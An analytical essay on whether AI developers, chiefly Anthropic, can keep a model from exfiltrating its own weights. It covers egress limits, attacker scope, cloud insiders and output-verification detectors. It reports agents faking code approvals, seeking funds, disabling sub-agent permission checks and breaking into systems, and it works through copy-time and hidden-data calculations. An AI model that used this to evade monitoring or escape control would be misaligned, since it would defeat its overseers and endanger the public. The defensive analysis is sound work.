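The rating for weight security fell earlier, in February. In the pilot, Anthropic had said its limits on outbound data and its two-party control gave fairly strong assurance against agents that were less capable than human experts or knew little about its systems. It thought an Opus 4 agent with a typical technical employee's permissions was unlikely, "though not impossible", to exfiltrate its weights, but it had no direct evaluation to support this.

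The February discussion of weight security is one sentence long and mentions only that specific measures exist. The most likely explanation for the lower rating is that the pilot's assurance was limited to fairly weak agents. Opus 4.6 was stronger, so the same controls could provide less reassurance.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered these measures together with sandboxes, which confine a model to a restricted environment, and monitors that can block an action. It judged that together they made any given attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed". That is only modest assurance, given that exfiltration cannot be reversed. If the phrase means a one-in-five chance of success, a model that makes two independent attempts has a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic did not expect many attempts, because it thought its monitoring would probably detect a failed one.

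### Running and paying for a copy

An escaped model needs hardware to run on. If it needed 16 rented chips at $3 an hour each, it would have to get about $35,000 a month or steal the equivalent computing power. Many small businesses earn that much, but they have bank accounts and legal identities, which an escaped model would lack.

Opus 4 was badly suited to this. It sometimes tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic also noted that agents of that generation often struggled with unfamiliar tools beyond a single computer or codebase, as in Project Vend, its experiment in having Claude run a small shop. The pilot's moderate rating seems reasonable on this evidence.

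In February, Anthropic wrote that such limitations would only "somewhat" restrict a copy of Opus 4.6, and lowered the rating to weak. It still saw a substantial risk that the copy would shut down because it ran out of money or hit technical errors. In April, it dropped the factor and kept only a general statement that sustained operation was probably near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits. It didn't explain the change, but the obvious reason is that the model is more capable.

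There are a few signs of what newer models can do. In the most serious case from the UK institute's tests, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It registered accounts anonymously and used a second account to fake someone else's approval of the change. An escaped model would have to create and coordinate identities in a similar way. But the agent had picked the wrong project to attack, which suggests that a long unsupervised operation would still go wrong fairly often.

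A second sign is harder to interpret. The office of US Representative Casar published a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the company's security incidents, listing questions it had not fully answered. These include how one of its models had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding. How close it came matters because an attempt that nearly worked would undermine this factor much more than one that failed at once.

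### How much harm an escape would do

For its "limited stakes" factor, Anthropic assumed that the earlier barriers had failed and still ranked self-exfiltration below most other pathways in its potential for catastrophic or irreversible harm.

The comparison offers limited reassurance, because the other pathways include corrupting the safety research on future models and distorting decisions in major governments. An escape could be less dangerous than those and still be very dangerous. Anthropic kept the argument almost unchanged from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview. If anything, the claim is stronger in the April version, which says that the potential for "major" harm is low, where the pilot said this of "catastrophic" harm. The relative ranking may well have held, because more capable models make the other pathways worse too, but the absolute harm from an escape has probably increased.

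thezvi makes this objection about Model 2, Anthropic's more capable internal model, and sees no reason to presume that its escape would not be "quite bad". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release it. On a test that uses past technical problems from inside Anthropic, thezvi reports, Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A rival developer or a government that obtained the weights would gain a research tool that Anthropic has chosen not to sell. This harm does not depend on Model 2 having bad goals or being able to pay for its own computers.

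Anthropic itself pointed out a version of this problem in February, noting that an escaped copy gives criminals and other bad actors a new place to steal the weights from, possibly with weaker security than Anthropic's own. By contrast, it thought rogue internal deployment posed a significant risk only if the model could keep operating effectively.

The limited-stakes argument, however, considers only what Claude itself would do after escaping, and leaves out what criminals could do with an escaped copy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the copy has a 10 percent chance of sustaining itself, and a 10 percent chance of doing serious harm if it does. That adds 1 percentage point of risk. If criminals have a 20 percent chance of getting hold of the copy, and a 15 percent chance of doing serious harm with it once they do, that adds another 3 points. In this example, proving that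 the model could never sustain itself would remove only a quarter of the risk.

### Whether catching an attempt is worth more than a success would cost

Anthropic also suggests under the same heading that catching an attempt could reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add, and that this might be true even if the company had no strong defenses specific to exfiltration.

This argument has some merit, because a caught attempt would be unusually clear evidence that a model was dangerous, and the developer could withdraw or retrain the model before it did anything worse. The disclosures of summer 2026 had a milder effect, leading Anthropic to raise its risk rating. But the evidence helps only if someone looks at it, and thezvi points out that Anthropic found its own incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts.

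The argument also depends on the odds. Let *c* be the chance of catching an attempt, *B* the benefit of catching it, *s* the chance that it succeeds and *D* the damage if it does. An attempt then reduces risk on balance only if:

*c* × *B* > *s* × *D*

With a 60 percent chance of catching an attempt and a 5 percent chance that it succeeds, this holds as long as the damage is less than 12 times the benefit. With a 30 percent chance of catching it and a 20 percent chance that it succeeds, the damage has to be less than 1.5 times the benefit. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's lower ratings for detection and security suggest that the real ones have moved in this direction, and Anthropic has not changed its sentence about catching Claude in the act.

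The benefit of catching an attempt has probably shrunk as well. If the most likely attempt is a reckless workaround, catching one would mostly confirm a fault Anthropic already knows about, and Anthropic would learn far less than it would from discovering a secret plan. Comparing caught attempts with successful ones also mixes different models, because clumsy models are easier to catch and those that succeed are likely to be more capable, and so to do more damage.

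Even if Anthropic is right, its argument does not justify weak controls. Better controls catch attempts that would otherwise succeed, which increases the benefit and reduces the damage. Honeypots can also provide some of the same evidence without putting the weights at risk, although a skeptic can always object that the model knew it was being tested. The argument also does not concern how much harm a successful escape would do, so it should not count toward a rating of that harm.

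### Models with restricted access

February's warning about theft concerned Opus 4.6, which Anthropic offered to the general public. Criminals could already use that model with Anthropic's safeguards in place, and stealing it would let them use it without those safeguards. Access to the Mythos models has been more restricted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that tests before release showed a significant leap in hacking ability, and that Anthropic delayed general release until it had new safeguards ready. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners.

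Fable 5, the version for general use, has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic runs more classifiers around it. These are separate programs that block dangerous requests, and a thief who copied the weights would not have to run them. The restrictions on Mythos 5 therefore work only as long as the weights stay inside Anthropic. It is hard to argue both that those restrictions matter a great deal and that an escape would have limited stakes.

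Anthropic could reply that hacking does serious but not catastrophic harm. Offensive hacking is not one of the four main threats in its policy. This reply suits the pilot, which was about catastrophe, better than the April update, which is about "major" harm. It also leaves out biological weapons, which are among the policy's main threats. A stolen copy of Fable 5 would also lose its safeguards against biological misuse. In Anthropic's company-wide February report, the misuse risks that an escape would amplify are those in the chapters on chemical and biological weapons.

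Another possible reply is that criminals already have good alternatives. According to the blog post, GLM 5.3, which is freely available, is about as capable as Mythos 5. If that is correct, stealing Mythos 5 would gain them little. But the comparison may come out differently for each model, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest hacking abilities of any model it has released. An escape would do the most damage soon after a new model is finished, because the alternatives are furthest behind then.

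A thief would have to discover the escaped copy, take several terabytes of data and find enough hardware to run it. These obstacles would stop many ordinary criminals, but probably not a well-funded group or a government. An escaped copy on a poorly secured server would be an attractive target, and according to the same post, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it checks customers more carefully and makes it harder to train imitations on its models' outputs.

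For models like these, a report should give separate ratings to the harm an escaped model might do on its own and the harm people might do with its weights. Anthropic's argument for a moderate rating covers only the first.

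## Deciding which attackers the weights must be protected from

A claim that model weights are secure doesn't mean much until the developer says who it is protecting them from. A control that stops a criminal with a stolen password may do nothing about an engineer whose job includes handling weights, and an intelligence agency may get past defenses against both. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year criminals have a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights, insiders 2 percent and foreign governments 5 percent. A developer that eliminated the risk from criminals could truthfully report excellent protection against them and still have about seven-eighths of its original risk.

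Which attackers matter also depends on the harm the developer is worried about. A government that already employs weapons scientists gains little by stealing a model that could help amateurs build a biological weapon, but it would be among the most dangerous thieves of a model that could speed up AI research.

### Who is in and out of scope under ASL-3

ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic has applied to its more capable models since May 2025. Its security goal is to keep the weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined "most attackers" to include hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. It also included government hacking programs, but only those that use broad, untargeted techniques.

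Anthropic excluded governments that target it specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have government-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws the defender doesn't yet know about).

It then split employees into two groups. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, and is in scope. A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access, and is out of scope. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the groups are defined only by access, regardless of skill or care. For example, an expert hacker in the accounts department with no such access would count as basic.

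People with little access can still find ways to gain more. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for roughly two weeks. They did not get any weights, but the incident is a good reason to include low-level insiders among the attackers the weights must be protected from.

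### The May 2025 change

Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from its security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. On its policy page, Anthropic calls this a minor revision to a footnote. Just before Anthropic first applied the standard, this small edit removed the requirement to protect the weights from the people best placed to take them.

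Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that could trigger ASL-3. For chemical and biological weapons, it mainly worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it said the threats generally involved AI systems carrying out sabotage from inside the company and did not depend on weight theft.

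The first reason is fairly good, but the second doesn't cover self-exfiltration, which is both weight theft and sabotage from inside. Anthropic listed self-exfiltration as a pathway in the pilot report five months later. Someone defending the exclusion today would need a different argument for that pathway.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 later in May 2025, it described the protections as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers and promised to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. Those insiders were still out of scope in August 2026.

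The justification for excluding governments has also changed. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that defending against governments and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". By August, it was also saying that no frontier developer meets that standard.

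Leaving a thief out of scope does little harm if the thief would gain nothing dangerous. But if the reason is that the developer can't stop the thief, the risk remains and the developer should estimate it in the report. This later reason is more candid and fits the newer models better, since a government could clearly use a model that is good at hacking or AI research.

Excluding insiders may also weaken the protection against outsiders. In a public argument about the policy, one commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected from organized criminals if the exception covered a large share of technical staff, because criminals commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. Anthropic could answer that a criminal using a stolen account is still an outsider, and that some of its controls, such as rules about which devices may connect, apply to whoever is using the account.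 That answer is reasonable, but it requires Anthropic to test those controls on the assumption that an attacker already controls a privileged account.

### Whether an AI agent is an excluded insider

Many of Anthropic's agents have permissions similar to those of the employees who use them. It therefore matters a great deal for self-exfiltration whether ASL-3 covers an agent with a technical employee's permissions, but the definition of a sophisticated insider doesn't mention AI.

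The ASL-3 definition applies to a model only if a model can be an insider. A security goal in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts AI systems as insiders. That goal is separate from the ASL-3 definition, but the company probably uses the word in the same sense in both.

An agent's access to weights depends on the account it works under and what that account may do or request. Every model runs on a system that processes weights, but that does not let it read the server's files. A model mostly just produces text, which other software turns into actions, often on a different machine.

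If an employee can request time-limited access to the systems that process weights, an agent with that employee's full permissions can presumably do the same. The agent would then meet the definition of a sophisticated insider, which requires only the ability to request access, even if a second person would almost certainly deny the request. An agent whose account cannot request such access is a basic insider and remains in scope.

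So some of Anthropic's agents, perhaps many, probably fall within the exclusion. This is an inference from the wording, not a position Anthropic has taken. It also depends on how many technical employees can request access and whether Anthropic removes that ability from the agents those employees run.

The same controls apply to such an agent even though it is out of scope, but Anthropic does not claim that they make the weights highly protected against it. In the pilot, Anthropic judged it unlikely but not impossible that such an agent would get the weights out. That is a weaker claim than "highly protected", and it concerned the much less capable Opus 4.

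In February, Anthropic said its security monitoring was aimed at outside attackers and malicious human insiders, and that it "may limit misaligned model actions internally as well". Because the monitoring wasn't designed for that second purpose, it is hard to rely on it to limit a model's actions without a test.

Agents also fit the categories badly because the ASL-3 list mostly assumes that hacking skill comes from outside and privileged access from inside, whereas an agent can have both. The July incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems, are some evidence of hacking skill. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that those models were intentionally running without cyber safeguards, so the incidents probably overstate what a model would do in a normal deployment. They are weaker evidence of what a model could do if it tried.

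An agent's access can also change during a task. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent working on a cluster with very sensitive resources when old instructions led it to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake, and there is no sign that the agent was after weights. But an employee who had classified the agent beforehand by its intended permissions would have got the wrong answer.

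A developer can avoid most of this confusion by listing its own AI agents as a separate attacker. For each group of agents, the developer would list the most powerful permissions they hold or can request, assume they are as skilled as the best model in use, and state how much protection it claims against them. It should also cover an agent working with a malicious employee, since each might be unable to steal the weights alone.

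### RAND's security levels

Developers each draw up their own list of attackers, so their claims are hard to compare. The closest thing to a common scale comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attack that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
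|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

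The steps between security levels are uneven, and the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. The same government might run both kinds of operation, so the difference is mostly in how much priority it gives them. A developer at SL4 should expect to hold off a government that is interested in its weights, but not one that makes stealing them a top priority.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is closest to RAND's SL3, though the two are not equivalent despite the matching numbers. Both cover criminal syndicates and corporate spies, but RAND includes insider threats in SL3, while Anthropic excludes the insiders with the most access from ASL-3.

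Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two more dangerous kinds of model: those that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. ASL-3 excludes malicious insiders with maximal access, up to the chief executive, but at the AI research threshold Anthropic also wants developers to make a strong argument that even these insiders could not do catastrophic harm.

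Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by governments, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic recommends for everyone from what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to complete several "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It had launched those projects by April 2026.

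Even SL4 might be too low for the most capable models. A reader commenting on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI developers need to get right, interpreted its proposed ASL-4 bar as about SL4, and thought that level would withstand routine government attacks but not top-priority ones. *The Checklist* predicts that the weights of the most capable models will be among the most sought-after resources in the world. If so, developers would need to plan for top-priority attacks. But SL5 may be years away for anyone, and a standard that nobody can meet doesn't help a developer decide what to do next.

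RAND's scale does not help much with self-exfiltration. It measures attackers by their people, time and money, and a model already inside the company needs little of each. Anthropic's recommendations on misaligned AI systems do not specify a RAND level. They call for evidence about the models' abilities and inclinations, and for compartmentalization and monitoring inside the company. A developer could truthfully claim SL4 and still have only a weak argument that its weights are protected from its own agents.

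### What other developers commit to

Google DeepMind uses the RAND scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. DeepMind's recommendation for weapons is lower than what Anthropic aims for with ASL-3, but the two companies recommend about the same level for automated research.

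The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and requires security controls to match each. It describes High security mostly through practices, such as threat modeling, restricted access, supply-chain checks and audits, rather than by listing which attackers are in and out of scope. OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for Critical models, and it committed to halting further development until it had.

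An auditor may find OpenAI's version easier to check, because they can confirm whether each practice is in place. But an outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI expects to stop a criminal gang, a rival company or a government. Anthropic's exclusions look worse mainly because Anthropic states them explicitly.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 names an attacker but gives little detail. The company said that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. On outsiders that is close to ASL-3, but it leaves open whether an employee with access to the weights counts as such an actor.

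All of these commitments mainly address theft by people. DeepMind and OpenAI also discuss models that evade human control, but like Anthropic, they handle that risk through separate safeguards. Someone assessing self-exfiltration at any of these companies has to combine two parts of its framework that were written for different purposes.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer must define a security goal that names the attackers it intends to protect against, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The developer must then choose controls that meet the goal.

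The Code explicitly treats exfiltration by models as a form of insider threat, alongside sabotage by models. It calls for controls that include sandboxes around the models and background checks on people who could reach the weights. It also counts a model's exfiltration of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer must send a first report within five days of learning of it.

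The Code makes exclusions like Anthropic's somewhat harder to justify. A developer that follows it has to name "insider threats", so it can't leave insiders out altogether, although that requirement doesn't specify how capable an insider the developer has to stop. The Code is also clearer than ASL-3 that a model can be an insider.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". They must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law sets no minimum level of security and does not specify which attackers developers must stop.

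SB 53 does not mention self-exfiltration, so whether the law covers it has to be inferred. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which would seem to cover self-exfiltration, and "internal parties" could be read to include an AI agent.

California's duty to report incidents is narrower. Exfiltration of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also trigger a report, if this happens outside a test and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. So a developer that discovered a human had stolen its weights might not have to report the theft as an incident if nobody had been hurt yet. That seems like a mistake, because the harm may come long after the theft, when it is too late to do much about it.

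### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic does not own all the computers that run its models. In February 2026, it was serving Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google competes directly with Anthropic in building AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft also build them.

In November 2025, when Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft, a critic argued publicly that the company was now violating its own policy. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critic saw no exception for teams at the cloud companies. With a senior executive's support, such a team could have extensive physical access to the machines that hold the weights. The critic concluded that Anthropic's security could be no better than its providers' security, and that this was probably not good enough.

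The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at around 6 percent. The critic objected because Anthropic had made a specific promise and did not appear to be keeping it.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but could not discuss particular partners. A second Anthropic employee argued that the May 2025 change put the scenario out of scope. On this view, people with authorized access at a partner company are also insiders.

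The critic objected that almost everyone would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader reading would raise the number of excluded people from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, but conceded having taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorized access to the weights themselves. The policy refers instead to access to systems that process the weights, and the employee did not know why it was worded that way.

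On the employee's reading, a data center worker who can touch the machines but isn't authorized to access the weights is in scope, so Anthropic has to be highly protected against that worker. The employee had the impression that it was, but admitted to not knowing all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

Another participant pointed out that large cloud companies design their systems so that their own operators cannot reach customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed Amazon's design and found no gaps in the company's claims about it. The critic answered that hardware has a long history of failing against attackers with unlimited physical access, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centers would need to do to withstand such attackers.

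Neither side proved its case. The review is better evidence than the critic allowed, at least about ordinary operators, but it covered only one provider. A design that resists a single rogue employee also may not resist a company acting deliberately. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in partners' environments, and that document would probably settle much of the argument.

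The employee's better argument was that ASL-3 was mainly a response to terrorists and other small groups, and a theft by Microsoft would do little to arm them. This is persuasive for Opus 4, but less so for a model that could speed up a rival's research. Anthropic accepts something like this in its recommendations for automated research, under which developers can stop treating each other as threats to their weights only if a credible industry-wide safety regime binds them.

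The employee also offered to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Three months later, Anthropic published its February report with the definition almost unchanged, still referring to "systems that process model weights". Elsewhere in the report, it described the excluded group as sophisticated insiders "or insiders who have persistent access", leaving out those who can request temporary access. So readers still can't tell whether a technician at a cloud company is in scope.

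The choice of which attackers to protect against is likely to matter more over time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers whose security is uneven. For each provider, a risk report should say which of the provider's staff the weights must be protected from and whether a model's outbound data is limited as strictly as on Anthropic's own systems.

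## Setting limits on outbound data

Model weights are unusually large for valuable secrets. A password or a page of source code can leave a network in a fraction of a second without anyone noticing the extra traffic, but several terabytes of weights take much longer and the transfer is more likely to be noticed. An egress (outbound traffic) bandwidth control takes advantage of this by limiting how fast, or how much, data may leave the systems that hold the weights.

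A limit on outbound data can be enforced by counting bytes, without recognizing the weights. It works the same way against a criminal, an employee or a model, as long as the data travels over the network. It is therefore better suited to preventing self-exfiltration than theft by staff, who might carry out a drive.

The limit can only be tight if legitimate output is small compared with the model's weights. Text output usually is. A long novel takes up about a megabyte, so a 2-terabyte model is as big as about two million long novels.

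### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes the company's egress controls as "preliminary". Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls and regarded many of them as established good practice, but it considered the egress controls more unusual and experimental.

At the time, Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights out undetected. The limits were presumably not yet that low. The company also said its security systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft.

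To set limits, Anthropic first had to understand what data was leaving its internal systems and how, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

By February 2026, Anthropic no longer used the word "preliminary". It said the limits made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than its earlier goal of "very difficult", and it didn't say whether it had reached that goal. It also listed two supporting controls. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, and the other separates parts of the network that differ in sensitivity. Without measures like these, an attacker might get around a strict limit at one exit by using another.

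In April, Anthropic repeated the February description and also reported automatic tests that check whether new infrastructure code breaks a security rule. For example, a test might check that two machines can't exchange network traffic if they aren't supposed to. Anthropic also acknowledged that its blocking measures, including weight security, were not directly aimed at the sabotage pathways in that report.

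Anthropic relied more on limits and monitors on network traffic to protect against code backdoors than against self-exfiltration. It counted them as part of a moderate factor against backdoors, presumably because it can still remove a backdoor it finds late.

In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company again listed egress limits among ten controls. It redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so readers can't tell whether the egress limits have a caveat.

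None of these descriptions gives a permitted rate, a minimum time to copy a model, or a number of exceptions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an exact threshold would help an attacker plan. But Anthropic's commitment to keep its practice in line with its description is easy to meet when the description has no numbers. The company could raise a limit tenfold and still truthfully say that the limit slows theft. It would be much easier to hold Anthropic to a statement such as "copying our largest model would take at least two weeks from any site", which wouldn't reveal the exact limit.

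### How long a copy would take

The basic calculation is simple:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

The table applies the formula to an assumed 2-terabyte (TB) model. Network engineers measure speed in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the model is 16 trillion bits. The sizes, rates and times are illustrative and do not describe any developer's actual limits.

| Permitted outbound rate | Time to copy 2 TB |
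|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | About 27 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | About 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | About 44 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | About 18.5 days |

At 1 Gbit/s, a thief who started copying the weights at midnight could finish before most of the staff arrived. At 100 Mbit/s, the copy would fit into a weekend. At 10 Mbit/s, it would take more than two working weeks, giving people many more chances to notice.

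These are minimum times, because they assume that the thief gets the whole permitted rate. A limit alone doesn't prevent theft, because even at 10 Mbit/s the thief has the model if nobody notices the transfer for 19 days.

A developer can also work out the limit from how quickly its staff could notice and stop a transfer. Suppose it believes this would take at most three days, and wants a tenfold margin in case it is wrong. Copying 2 TB then has to take at least 30 days, which means a limit of about 6 Mbit/s. If the developer can't get the limit that low, it has to respond faster or accept a smaller margin.

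### What legitimate traffic does to the cap

A limit on outbound data has to leave room for the answers a company sends to customers who pay for access to its model. Suppose a service produces one million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at 4 bytes each. It sends out 4 megabytes a second, or 32 Mbit/s, so a limit of 10 Mbit/s would be too low for the service to work.

At that rate, 2 TB equals about 5.8 days of the service's entire output. A thief couldn't use all of that output, because customers would notice their answers had turned into gibberish. If a thief could divert only 1 percent unnoticed, the copy would take about 579 days, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

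The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent. If the true figure were 10 percent, the copy would take 58 days. A developer that relies on this argument therefore needs evidence of how much of its output someone could misuse undetected.

The size of the service matters just as much, because the protection weakens as the service grows unless the model grows too. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 1.5 million tokens a second, so the assumed service is somewhat smaller than OpenAI was in early 2024. A service ten times as large as the assumed one would emit 2 TB every 14 hours, and diverting 1 percent of that output would yield a copy of the weights in 58 days.

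Only the systems that serve customers need a limit that high, though. A cluster that trains models or stores their weights has little reason to send out millions of words a second. Separate limits for each kind of system can therefore be much tighter than a single company-wide limit, which would have to be high enough for the busiest product. Images and audio also take far more bytes than text, so a developer that offers them would do well to keep that traffic away from the machines holding its most sensitive weights.

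### Sending out less than the model's own size

Greenblatt proposed a stricter version of the idea, which limits the total data that the servers running a model may send out over its lifetime. If that total is smaller than the weights, nobody can steal the whole model over the network, even after taking over every server.

Whether this is possible depends on how much text a model writes compared with its size. Greenblatt started from a rule of thumb in research on efficient training that a model has about one parameter (one weight) for every 20 tokens of training text. He also argued that a company's best model probably won't write vastly more text than it was trained on, because with that much use it would be worth paying to train a better model. The number of tokens written might then be similar to the number of parameters, or perhaps a few orders of magnitude larger.

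That isn't low enough on its own, so Redwood Research suggested compressing the answers. The scheme uses two data centers and a second, weaker model that the company could afford to lose:

1. The outer data center receives a customer's question and passes it to the inner one, which holds the valuable weights.
2. The strong model in the inner data center writes an answer.
3. The inner data center compresses the answer, using the weak model's predictions of what the strong model would write. A token that the weak model finds easy to predict takes almost no space.
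4. The outer data center has its own copy of the weak model, which it uses to restore the full answer for the customer.

Only the compressed answer counts against the limit. The developer can use even less of the limit by keeping intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts inside the data center, and by having researchers who use the model heavily work in a neighboring data center with its own upload limit.

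Fabien Roger tested the compression step for the post by training small models to imitate larger ones from the same family. The larger models' answers compressed to less than 1 bit per token, compared with 32 bits (4 bytes) uncompressed. Reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

That difference matters a lot in Greenblatt's main example, in which a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the text takes up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, it takes up 100 TB, the same as the weights, and without compression it would take up about 3,200 TB.

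The assumed model size looks too high for current models. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a Lucid Computing blog post, uses an estimate of 6 trillion parameters for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 12 TB. With weights that small, the same 800 trillion tokens would use up most of the budget even at 0.1 bits per token.

The trend toward reasoning models also helps the defender. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), later commented that these models do a lot of work that users never see. OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably used more computation per token sent to users than the original GPT-4, despite possibly being smaller. If the hidden reasoning stays inside the limited area, the developer sends out less data for the same amount of computation.

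If the limit is a software setting on the servers, someone who controls the servers may also control the limit. Redwood Research therefore suggested putting several independent meters on the outgoing cable, ideally built from different hardware, and using a cable that physically can't carry data faster than a set rate. It also suggested that everything enter the building at one point and that guards search people as they leave.

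Greenblatt described the post as about four hours of work by someone who was not a security expert. He gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of fairly cheaply forcing attackers to break the data center's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense even without such a strong guarantee. The second estimate is more relevant to a risk report today, because Anthropic hasn't claimed anything like a lifetime budget, and a developer can benefit from a rate limit long before it can rule out theft over the network.

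### Checking the output itself

A bandwidth limit relies only on the amount and speed of traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, contrasts this with network taps, which also collect the content. With the content, a developer can rerun a model's work on separate machines and check that the answers match. This check addresses the weak point in the 579-day calculation because it limits how much of the legitimate output a thief could use.

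Karvonen (2024) proposed an early version of the idea in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. Perplexity measures how surprising a piece of text is to a language model, so a filter can flag answers with unusually high perplexity. The filter takes little compute and would catch crude attempts, but text can hide data and still look ordinary.

A stronger check compares each answer with the one the model should have given. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server then picks one at random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can rerun the process and should get almost the same text. If an intruder has taken over the server and is hiding data in its choice of words, the two versions will differ.

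*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on this principle. A separate, isolated server does the checking, so the machines that serve customers can stay fast. Checking an answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together.

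The match is only approximate, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from run to run. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. An intruder could try to hide data in this normal variation, so the researchers measured it and calculated how much information it could conceal.

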